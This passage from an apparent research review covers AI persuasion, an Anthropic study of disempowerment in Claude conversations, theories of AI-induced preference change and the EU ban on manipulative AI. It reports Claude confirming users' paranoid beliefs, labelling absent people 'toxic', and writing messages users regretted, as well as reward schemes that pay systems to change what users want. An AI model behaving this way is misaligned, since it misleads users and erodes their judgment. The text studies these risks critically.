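The studies give very different answers about how long a chatbot's influence lasts:

| Study | Contact with the chatbot | Last measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Three conversations | Straight afterwards | Not tested later |
| Rahman and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes | After the next dilemma | Almost nothing |
| Teng and colleagues | 5 minutes per event | 14 to 16 days | Ratings still changed |
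| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy views | About 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | About 10 minutes | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Every other day | End of three weeks | Shift still present |
| Shi and colleagues, longer study | Daily | Within 28 days | Preference had shifted |

The largest study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, also has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, they asked 2,782 of their participants about the same policies again. The AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants who were only telling the researchers what they thought the researchers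 wanted to hear would be unlikely to continue for months, so the AI's remaining effect is probably a real change of mind in a few people, or a slight one in many.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the Hong Kong study. If the AI's effect on policy views had faded at a constant rate over ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months. After two weeks, nearly 12 of the 12.9 points would have been left, and anyone who stopped measuring then would have reported a lasting effect. The effect may instead have dropped quickly and then levelled off, but without measurements in between, nobody can tell which happened.

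Teng and colleagues speculate that AI persuasion may outlast human influence, because earlier research found that people conform to others' opinions for no more than three days. Their study had no human persuaders, so it cannot test this. In the larger study, which had both AI and human persuaders, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans' effect. The difference is in the predicted direction, but both shares are small.

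The questions researchers ask also affect what they find. The participants in Hong Kong rated the same events each time and could remember the arguments they had heard about them. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma, which may have brought other values to mind. Influence on one opinion can last without changing a person's values as a whole.

Small studies can easily miss a small lasting effect. If a seventh of the effect that Rahman and colleagues found had lasted, it would have been about 0.06 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, and their study had 200 in total. Their result therefore rules out a large lasting effect much more convincingly than a small one. The Hong Kong study had even fewer people, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

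The effect of one conversation fades, but this may matter little for people who talk to a chatbot every day, because they soon have another. It is unclear whether the effects also build up. In the sycophancy trial, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but the change in where they would seek advice appeared early and persisted without clearly growing. The trial lasted three weeks, which may be too short for other changes to appear.

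Longer trials are difficult to run. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants drop out, and that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. The volunteers may also be unusual. The longest controlled study it describes lasted 12 weeks. Companies' records of ordinary conversations avoid some of these problems, but those users were not randomly assigned to a chatbot.

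## What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

Anthropic has such records for its chatbot Claude, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used them in *Who's in Charge?* to estimate how often a chatbot might mislead people or take over their decisions in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the others at the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, which studies AI safety. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That estimate depends on their definition of a case and on how well Claude, which rated the conversations, applied it.

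### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. The definition takes her circumstances as given. For example, a prisoner has few choices, but he can still understand his position and act on his values within it.

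Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could disempower her in three ways:

- It leads her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species.
- She knows the facts, but the conversation pressures her, without her noticing, into judging that economic needs should come first, which is not true to her values.
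- She knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she is short of time and asks the chatbot to write her public comment. The comment does not express her position.

A chatbot that wrongly turned a supporter of the project against it would disempower her just as much.

By values, the researchers mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations. The second case comes closest to a preference shift, but she may make a judgment that goes against her underlying values without those values changing. The definition is less clear about someone whose values have changed, because it uses those values as the standard.

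A change in behaviour does not count as disempowerment by itself, since nearly all technology changes what people do. Losing a skill counts only if people needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is therefore not disempowered. Deferring to others is also acceptable unless it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that are not one's own. For example, children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them.

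Situational disempowerment also differs from a loss of agency, since a disempowered cult recruit may be very effective at pursuing aims that are not her own. The woman who let a chatbot write her comment is also disempowered, although she could have written it herself. The researchers focus on what happens to a person in one situation, while the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment concerns human influence over whole institutions. The researchers still expect small cases to add up, since someone who ends a friendship because of a false belief has to live with the result.

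### Why the study measures potential

Someone reading a transcript can rarely tell what the user's values are, and so usually cannot tell whether the user's judgments depart from those values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls which medicines a patient can get and shapes what the patient believes about her illness. Whether this disempowers the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests.

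For beliefs, potential depends mostly on what the chatbot does, such as confirming a doubtful claim. For value judgments and actions, it depends largely on how much the user delegates. A user who repeatedly asks Claude whether she has behaved badly can therefore get a high rating even if she would have reached the same verdict alone.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. For actions, the main sign was that users expressed regret. For beliefs, it was that users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it.

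### How Claude rated the conversations

The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that people had on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. They processed it in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which users had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or about 7 per cent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. If it was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs of actual distortion.
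3. Opus 4.5 wrote short descriptions of what happened in the conversations.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. To protect privacy, the researchers read these summaries instead of the conversations.

Opus 4.5 also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: whether the user treats the chatbot as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it to function, or is vulnerable, for instance because of a crisis.

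The model's instructions were to consider how often a pattern occurred, how much was at stake, how confident Claude sounded and whether the user pushed back. For value judgments, a mild case is a user who asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates and is told that it was, while a severe case is a user who asks more than 40 times whether he is a good person. Cases where Claude agrees with a value judgment the user has already made do not count.

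To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The 96 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds because each scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

This check also provides little evidence about false alarms. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, or 1 per cent of those that passed the first step. If it had wrongly given just 1 in 200 of those conversations a severe rating, nearly half of the 1,140 would be false alarms. A check of 50 conversations would usually miss an error that rare. In a separate test, the first step made the opposite error, discarding about 12 per cent of conversations with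 moderate or severe potential.

The results contain some visible mistakes. Opus 4.5 flagged 539 conversations as ones where users seemed to treat Claude as an authority, but in the second most common type of these, users had told Claude to call them "Master" or act as their servant. The researchers warn that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

### How often it happened

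Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The paper gives the rate of 1 in 1,300 as 0.076 per cent. Potential for distorted actions was the most common kind at the lower levels but the rarest at the severe level, probably because a severe rating requires someone to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, which few people do in a single conversation.

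Signs of actual distortion were rarer. The model found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. It found no signs of distorted value judgments, the category closest to a change in what people want. But the method could hardly have detected such a change, because the user would have had to recognise and mention it in the same conversation. The researchers had also found no confirmed example to test this part of the rating on.

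The potential for disempowerment varied by topic, so the overall rates are a poor guide to any particular use of Claude. It was rare in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of at least one kind in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5 per cent for relationships.

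Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. The model generally flagged both potential and actual disempowerment more often when any of the amplifying factors was more severe. This does not establish that vulnerable people are easier to influence, because someone going through a divorce, for example, may ask more questions that count as delegating a judgment.

To show what such rates could mean at scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

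100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

That is 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs, 48,000 with signs of actually distorted beliefs, and 18,000 with signs of distorted actions. The researchers call the 100 million figure conservative because ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users.

The number of conversations may be conservative, but the rate is uncertain. The researchers expect it to vary between chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users. It might be higher for a chatbot that people use less for programming. The calculation also scales up any false positives, and it counts conversations instead of people, so someone who discusses the same conspiracy theory with Claude in a new conversation every evening would count seven times in a week.

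### Agreement, verdicts and scripts

When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and seldom by making things up. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them, and offered coincidences as evidence. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with more elaborate theories. Most conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs escalated in this way. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

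In conversations about value judgments, users typically asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and sometimes told the user to leave. Most of these conversations neither escalated nor eased, as users kept returning for another verdict on the same situation.

In cases involving users' actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to romantic interests, emojis included, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages as written and then ask what to say next. Claude also drafted job applications and planned financial and medical decisions.

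In all three patterns, users generally asked for what they got. Anthropic stresses that users gave up their judgment voluntarily, and that Claude went along with this rather than pushing them in a particular direction. If so, these conversations differ from the experiments in which researchers gave an assistant a hidden aim. But a chatbot trained on approval can learn to exploit a user's weakness without being given such an aim, as happened with the simulated gamblers.

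Some users appeared to act on what Claude had told them. Those who had adopted false beliefs ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most of them continued to hold those beliefs. Users who sent messages Claude had written often regretted it, saying that the words did not sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

A transcript also leaves out facts that matter to these cases. If a woman's partner really is abusive, Claude may be right to say so, and leaving him may be what her values require. A man who already believed that his neighbours were spying on him might have found agreement elsewhere. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much Claude changed anyone's beliefs or actions.

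Sharma and colleagues argue that their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because many people never notice that they have been misled, and others don't return to the chatbot to complain. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but enough false alarms could still make the total too high. The researchers checked this part of the rating on only a handful of real examples.

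### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers tracked changes over time using 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply from around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual disempowerment also increased that summer but later became less common.

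The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it took several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more sudden. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating it.

Better models may also have given people fewer faulty answers to complain about, so that other conversations made up more of the ratings. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76 to 84 per cent. If it rose only because complaints became rarer, every other kind of conversation would have increased its share by about a tenth, which may be too little to explain an increase that the researchers call sharp. They could not determine which of these causes mattered most.

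### Approval and regret

In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and across subject areas, so the difference isn't just due to people rating personal advice more kindly than computer code. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who trust Claude may both delegate more to it and rate it more highly, whatever it says.

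Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values on Claude's advice had below-average ratings. But the researchers found these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so someone who sent a message written by Claude and was delighted with the result would not have been counted. The low ratings therefore confirm that some people regretted following Claude's advice, but not that most people who follow it do.

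Users who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, still rated their conversations above average. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings would be rewarding it for misleading users.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour disempowering ones. Preference models supply the reward in training from human feedback.

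The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them were disempowering. The preference model picked the best of a few replies, then the best of a larger number. If it favoured disempowering replies, they should have made up a larger share of its picks when it had more replies to choose from, but that share stayed about the same.

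So the preference model did little to encourage disempowering replies, but it did little to prevent them either, even when it had alternatives. Suppose 40 per cent of the replies to a message are disempowering. A model that always avoided them would pick one out of four only if all four were disempowering:

0.4⁴ ≈ 0.03

A model that ignored the difference would pick one 40 per cent of the time. The tested preference model behaved more like this model than like the first. The result might have been worse with a model trained only on users' thumbs-up ratings.

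### A company rating its own product

Claude models wrote the replies in the main study, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them. It had also taken part in about 13 per cent of the conversations. It might miss faults that it shares with other Claude models, or rate a moral verdict as reasonable because it would have given the same one. It might also be too strict, if its training discourages telling people what to do. The human check of 50 conversations is too small to show whether it made these errors.

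Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the models so that others could compare chatbots. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but they cannot check the rates for Claude because they cannot read the conversations. Publication at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, does not solve that problem. Anthropic did publish results that reflect badly on its product, including the rise over time and users' approval, which is some reason to trust it.

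Anthropic (2026) has since let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The three teams studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so none of them checked the rates of disempowerment. They were free to publish findings that Anthropic might not like, but they also relied on Claude to label the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the labels are sensitive to how a question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. According to its appendix, Anthropic also altered or removed groups covering about 3 to 4 per cent of the conversations it reviewed for each study.

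Other follow-up work has taken the categories as given. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), for example, matches the goals of a course on using AI to the three kinds of distortion but does not test whether Claude identifies them correctly.

### Help that people wanted

Some of the replies that Opus 4.5 labeled disempowering in the preference-model test look like ordinary help. In one example, a parent has turned off the television after an hour, as agreed, and a three-year-old is screaming. The parent asks whether to allow ten more minutes. Both replies advise keeping to the limit and suggest nearly the same words to say to the child. Opus 4.5 labeled only one of them disempowering, apparently because the other added that the parent knows the child best.

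In another example, someone who has not eaten by one in the afternoon is too tired to think and asks Claude to decide what to do. The two replies compared both recommend eating and then going back to work. The reply that only gives this advice counted as disempowering, while the one that also hands the decision back to the user did not. The preference model scored the direct reply higher, and the tired user might well prefer it too. People can let Claude make a small decision for an afternoon and still be in charge of their lives.

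Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments were inconsistent and sometimes depended only on phrases such as "you know best". They also accept that deferring to a chatbot is not disempowering in itself, and that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. Their definition allows for this, but their measure of disempowerment potential largely does not, because it counts extensive delegation of personal decisions as a risk whether or not the user wanted it. The figure of 8 per cent for relationships probably includes both people who would regret handing over a decision and people who were glad of the help. Researchers would have to ask users some time later to tell the two groups apart. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials.

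Some evidence suggests that people usually stay in control when they delegate. The Stanford team found that people handed Claude tasks with serious consequences in more than half of conversations, but that they set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. These figures cover all kinds of use, however, and someone may edit Claude's draft of a legal letter but send the messages it writes for her boyfriend unchanged.

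*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026) is an in-depth study of 51 daily chatbot users. It concluded that people's use depends on how much agency they feel they gain, which supports the view that many people delegate by choice. But feeling more agency doesn't prove that a person has more, since a user who thinks Claude has helped him uncover a conspiracy would probably feel it too.

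## Which preferences should count when a system changes them

Suppose a music service keeps recommending opera to a man who rates it 2 out of 10, and a year later he rates it 8. Over the same year, a games app keeps offering slot machines to a woman, and her rating of them also rises from 2 to 8. Most people would be pleased for the man and worried about the woman, but a rule based only on the ratings has to treat the two changes alike. Both changes would be acceptable if the rule only required the rating to rise, and neither would be if it required a high rating at the start.

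*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) makes this point with a different pair of cases. In one, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want them, but if he sees them he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She dislikes the nudges at the time, but wants them once she has more energy. The paper models both cases with identical numbers, yet many people would favor Bob's earlier preferences and Diana's later ones.

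A critic could reply that something must be missing from the numbers, such as the money the woman loses or what the man had hoped to become. Carroll and colleagues agree, but doubt that designers could find out and write down everything that matters. Designers would also have to decide whose judgment of those facts should count.

### The earlier self

A designer who fears manipulation might judge every change in a person's preferences by what that person wanted beforehand. This standard would protect someone who doesn't want to gamble from being drawn to slot machines, but it would also keep someone with no interest in opera from coming to enjoy it. Applied strictly, it would rule out most of the changes that people consider part of growing up.

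The earlier self may also lack the experience needed to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know in advance what some experiences will be like. Nobody can learn from a description what durian, a pungent fruit, tastes like or whether they will enjoy it. Similarly, if the man had never sat through an opera, his first rating was little more than a guess. Some such experiences also change what a person cares about most, as becoming a parent often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can change a person's plans and the people and activities she prefers.

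Sometimes there is still a strong case for following a person's earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant has a good reason to hesitate, because she foresaw this request and told it to refuse. But they also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants at the start of treatment. If he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

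### The later self

According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. The man's new taste for opera passes this test, but so does the woman's taste for slot machines if she has no regrets. The test is flawed because any influence that works well enough will also make the person approve of it.

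The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), discusses a similar problem using the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to what is available "adaptive preferences". If satisfying preferences is all that matters, nobody harms the fox by keeping the grapes from him. And if preferences could adapt without limit, the goal of satisfying them would give no guidance, because any action would eventually satisfy them. A system that can condition its users is close to this position, because it can satisfy them by changing their preferences to fit what it provides, as well as by meeting the preferences they already have.

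Elster accepts what he calls character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their own desires, as a Buddhist might. He objects to changes like the fox's, which happen through a process the fox is not aware of. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates Elster's complaint, that such preferences are not autonomous, from an objection by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. They worry about people who have adapted to deprivation and so feel better than their circumstances warrant, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. A girl whose family never let her go to school may say she doesn't want to go, but her contentment does not show that she has lost nothing.

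By the same reasoning, the woman's rating of 8 is poor evidence that she is better off if she has also lost her savings. But discounting her rating requires someone else to decide what a good life includes. Hayek suspected Galbraith of doing this when Galbraith dismissed people's wants as manufactured.

Many adaptive preferences also seem sensible. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adapted to her circumstances, and few people would call her new preference a mistake. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that such preferences can be fully rational, and separates good from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. This test is more demanding than asking whether the person enjoys something. Asking people to appraise their preferences after some time away from the system would be more informative still, though a deep enough change would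 survive that too.

### The self without the system

Designers could instead ask what the person would have come to want if the system had never existed. This standard allows for ordinary changes that come with age and changing friends, but it still rules out the opera if the man would never have discovered it without the system. If a casino had opened near the woman's home and her friends had started going every Friday, she might have come to rate slot machines 8 anyway, and the standard would then allow the app's influence.

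The judgment of a system's effect on preferences also depends on the alternative it is compared with, such as the random feed in the 2022 proposal on "safe shifts". If tutors and therapists were allowed to change people only in ways they would have changed anyway, there would be little reason to hire them.

### What people want to want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a causal comparison can show whether a system changed someone but not whether she welcomes the change. That depends on her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about what she prefers. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on a whole kind of cooking. A recommender that brought about this change would benefit its user.

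Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can distinguish the man's new taste for opera from the woman's new taste for slot machines. He may always have wished he understood opera, while she may be ashamed of how much she enjoys gambling. Ashton and Franklin would call his taste a "righteous pleasure" and hers a "guilty pleasure". The judgment would change if she had wanted a new hobby and he was neglecting his children to listen to opera.

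The main weakness of this standard is that a system can influence meta-preferences too, as a cult does with its recruits. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. They concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her apparent approval. How easily a system could do this is an open question.

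A person's meta-preferences can deserve less weight than their ordinary preferences. A man whose church taught him that dancing is sinful may wish he did not enjoy it, and a system that helped him stop enjoying it would not obviously be serving him. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection.

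### A model in which wants can change

Carroll and colleagues compare such standards mathematically. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system in state s takes an action a, reaches a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The objective is to maximize total reward. The function R stays fixed, which amounts to assuming that people's preferences never change.

The new model replaces R with a set of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. This state includes her preferences but also her beliefs and moods, so a change in θ need not be a preference shift in the strict sense. The system's action can affect both the world and the person, with probabilities

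P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process, after the standard model it extends. To define a total reward in this model, a designer has to decide which version of the person's preferences to use to evaluate each step.

In the example with Bob, his original self gives the system 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he gives it 100 points for showing them. Over ten steps, the two courses of action earn these totals:

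| Whose ratings count | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob at each moment | 800 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

In the middle row, the system loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine. A system that counts Bob's ratings at each moment therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

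Carroll and colleagues argue that having Bob rate the change far below −100 at the start, if he thinks it is that bad, would not settle the matter. The later Bob could then raise his own rating to protect the life he now prefers, and the earlier Bob could lower his again, without end. Adding up the ratings also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

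The result does not depend on Bob's exact numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If a system can earn a higher average rating after changing the person than it ever could without the change, then scoring it by the ratings the person gives at each moment rewards it for making the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

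### Eight definitions of success

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change:

| Notion | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Rewards changing people into selves who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Can freeze people's wants, or pursue aims they have abandoned |
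| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on them, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Makes systems less capable and still permits some influence |
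| Privileged reward | One self that designers consider the right one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

A system that optimizes initial reward can still have reason to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, the system keeps him that way, and if he recovers, it tries to change him back.

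Myopic reward fails in the case of clickbait, because a system that considers only the next step never counts the readers it puts off.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, lets a system act only if every self the person could become would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one self without making another worse off. The rule resembles the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. It is very cautious in the simple examples, where the system leaves Bob alone but also does nothing to get Diana off the couch.

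The rule can be too permissive when a service is more varied. Suppose a woman would rate each of ten evenings 5 without the app, for a total of 50. The app offers puzzles that she rates 6 and slot machines that she rates 2 at first and 8 later. If it fills eight evenings with puzzles and two with slot machines, the total is 8 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 52 by her original ratings and 8 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 64 by her later ones. Both totals are above 50, so the rule allows the app to give her a taste for gambling as long as the puzzles are good enough to offset her low original rating of the slot machines.

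Some existing training methods resemble notions in the table, though the comparisons rest on simplifications. Recommenders that maximise total engagement come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on human judgments can resemble final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain sycophancy.

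Carroll and colleagues use toy examples with invented numbers, which show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Their model also assumes that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. They argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, since the choice between selves remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. In their view, designers can either hold back unless an action is good by every standard or make contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable.

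### Asking for consent

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it. They base this on film classification, which warns people about violence or sex in advance, though not about the effect a film will have on them. A recommender could also show a user the tastes it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether they fit how she sees herself. It could then treat a wrong inference as an anomaly instead of a new taste.

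To do this, a company would have to measure how each recommendation affects a particular user's preferences and whether she wants that effect. Measuring the effect is much harder than predicting a click, because one video among thousands rarely has a visible effect by itself. The company could ask the user whether she wants the effect, but Paul's argument suggests that she may not know. The man could hardly have given an informed answer if asked whether he wanted to become an opera lover.

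Ashton and Franklin report no experiment. The closest evidence so far is the phone study by Allcott and colleagues. Most participants chose to limit their own time on tempting apps, so people will act on preferences about their own behaviour if they have a convenient tool. But these limits restrict what people do, and participants did not have to foresee what an app would lead them to want.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They hold that how a preference changes matters as well as what it becomes, and that people have "preference-change preferences" about how their preferences change. Drawing on earlier writers, they favour change that engages a person's capacity to reflect, serves her interests and helps her pursue her own goals. They accept learning and deliberate self-improvement, but not subliminal influence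 or induced addiction.

This distinction explains much of the unease about the slot machines, but it does not give companies a test they could apply. The man may have come to like opera because he heard a lot of it, without reflecting. If so, a strict requirement of reflection would count against the music service too. To apply the distinction, researchers would have to measure whether people understand how a system is changing them, whether they accept being changed that way and whether it serves their goals. Franklin and colleagues call for experiments on preference change but do not report any.

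### Limits on how fast and how far

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also want to govern how preferences change. They argue that people form preferences partly through using technology, so a system cannot avoid influencing those preferences. In their model, the system's objective is to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints they call meta-preferences. The model represents beliefs separately from preferences. It also separates what the AI does from how designers present it, so that harm can be attributed to an app's layout as well as its algorithm.

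| Constraint | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How much a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | How much she wishes, at the end, that things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences are from those she would have had under a baseline system |
| Epistemic integrity | Whether factual errors that shape her preferences have grown |
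| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control she keeps over her future when the system is unsure what she wants |

Three of these could help distinguish the slot machines from the opera. Gambling may conflict with the woman's wish to save for a house, depend on a mistaken belief about her chances of winning, and leave her with debts that limit what she can do next. Each of these is easier to check than whether her new taste is authentic.

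The other two constraints share problems with the simpler standards. Reflective endorsement depends on the person's judgment after the change, so a system could pass by conditioning people thoroughly enough that they approve. Bounded influence needs a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran admit that what would happen without intervention is not a good enough baseline when people are already heading for addiction or violence.

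The formula for bounded influence has a further problem. It adds up the gap between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step. Suppose the man's rating of opera rises by one point a month for six months and would otherwise have stayed at 2. By the sixth month, the total is

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21

If he then keeps liking opera, the total grows by 6 every month and reaches 57 after a year. A lasting change therefore eventually uses up any fixed allowance, even if it was slow and welcome. Kanwal and Tran add a limit at each step, meant to restrict speed. As written, it restricts the size of the gap, so a limit that allows the man to reach 8 after six months would also allow him to reach 8 in one month.

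A system could also achieve inner coherence in an unwelcome way. If the woman's gambling conflicts with her wish for a house, persuading her to stop wanting the house would remove the conflict as surely as helping her gamble less. A person who begins to doubt a prejudice he grew up with may also feel more inner conflict for a time, even though he is changing for the better.

Kanwal and Tran present the model as a sketch and report no trial on people. They leave open how to measure each quantity, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also note that measuring preferences can change them, since people judge a medical treatment differently when told the chance of survival rather than the chance of death. An app that regularly asked the woman how she felt about gambling would need a comparison group of people it did not ask.

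## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in points (a) and (b), bans AI systems that distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator can apply these provisions without deciding which of a person's preferences should count, such as whether a desire to gamble on slot machines is authentic. But the regulator still has to decide what counts as manipulation, what the person would otherwise have done and how bad the result is.

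The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What a regulator has to prove

Both provisions apply to companies that put an AI system on the market and to those that use one. Point (a) is about the technique a system uses, and point (b) is about the people it exploits. Each ban applies only if all its elements are present and plausibly linked by cause and effect.

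| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Not on the Commission's reading, though "purposefully" is open to dispute |
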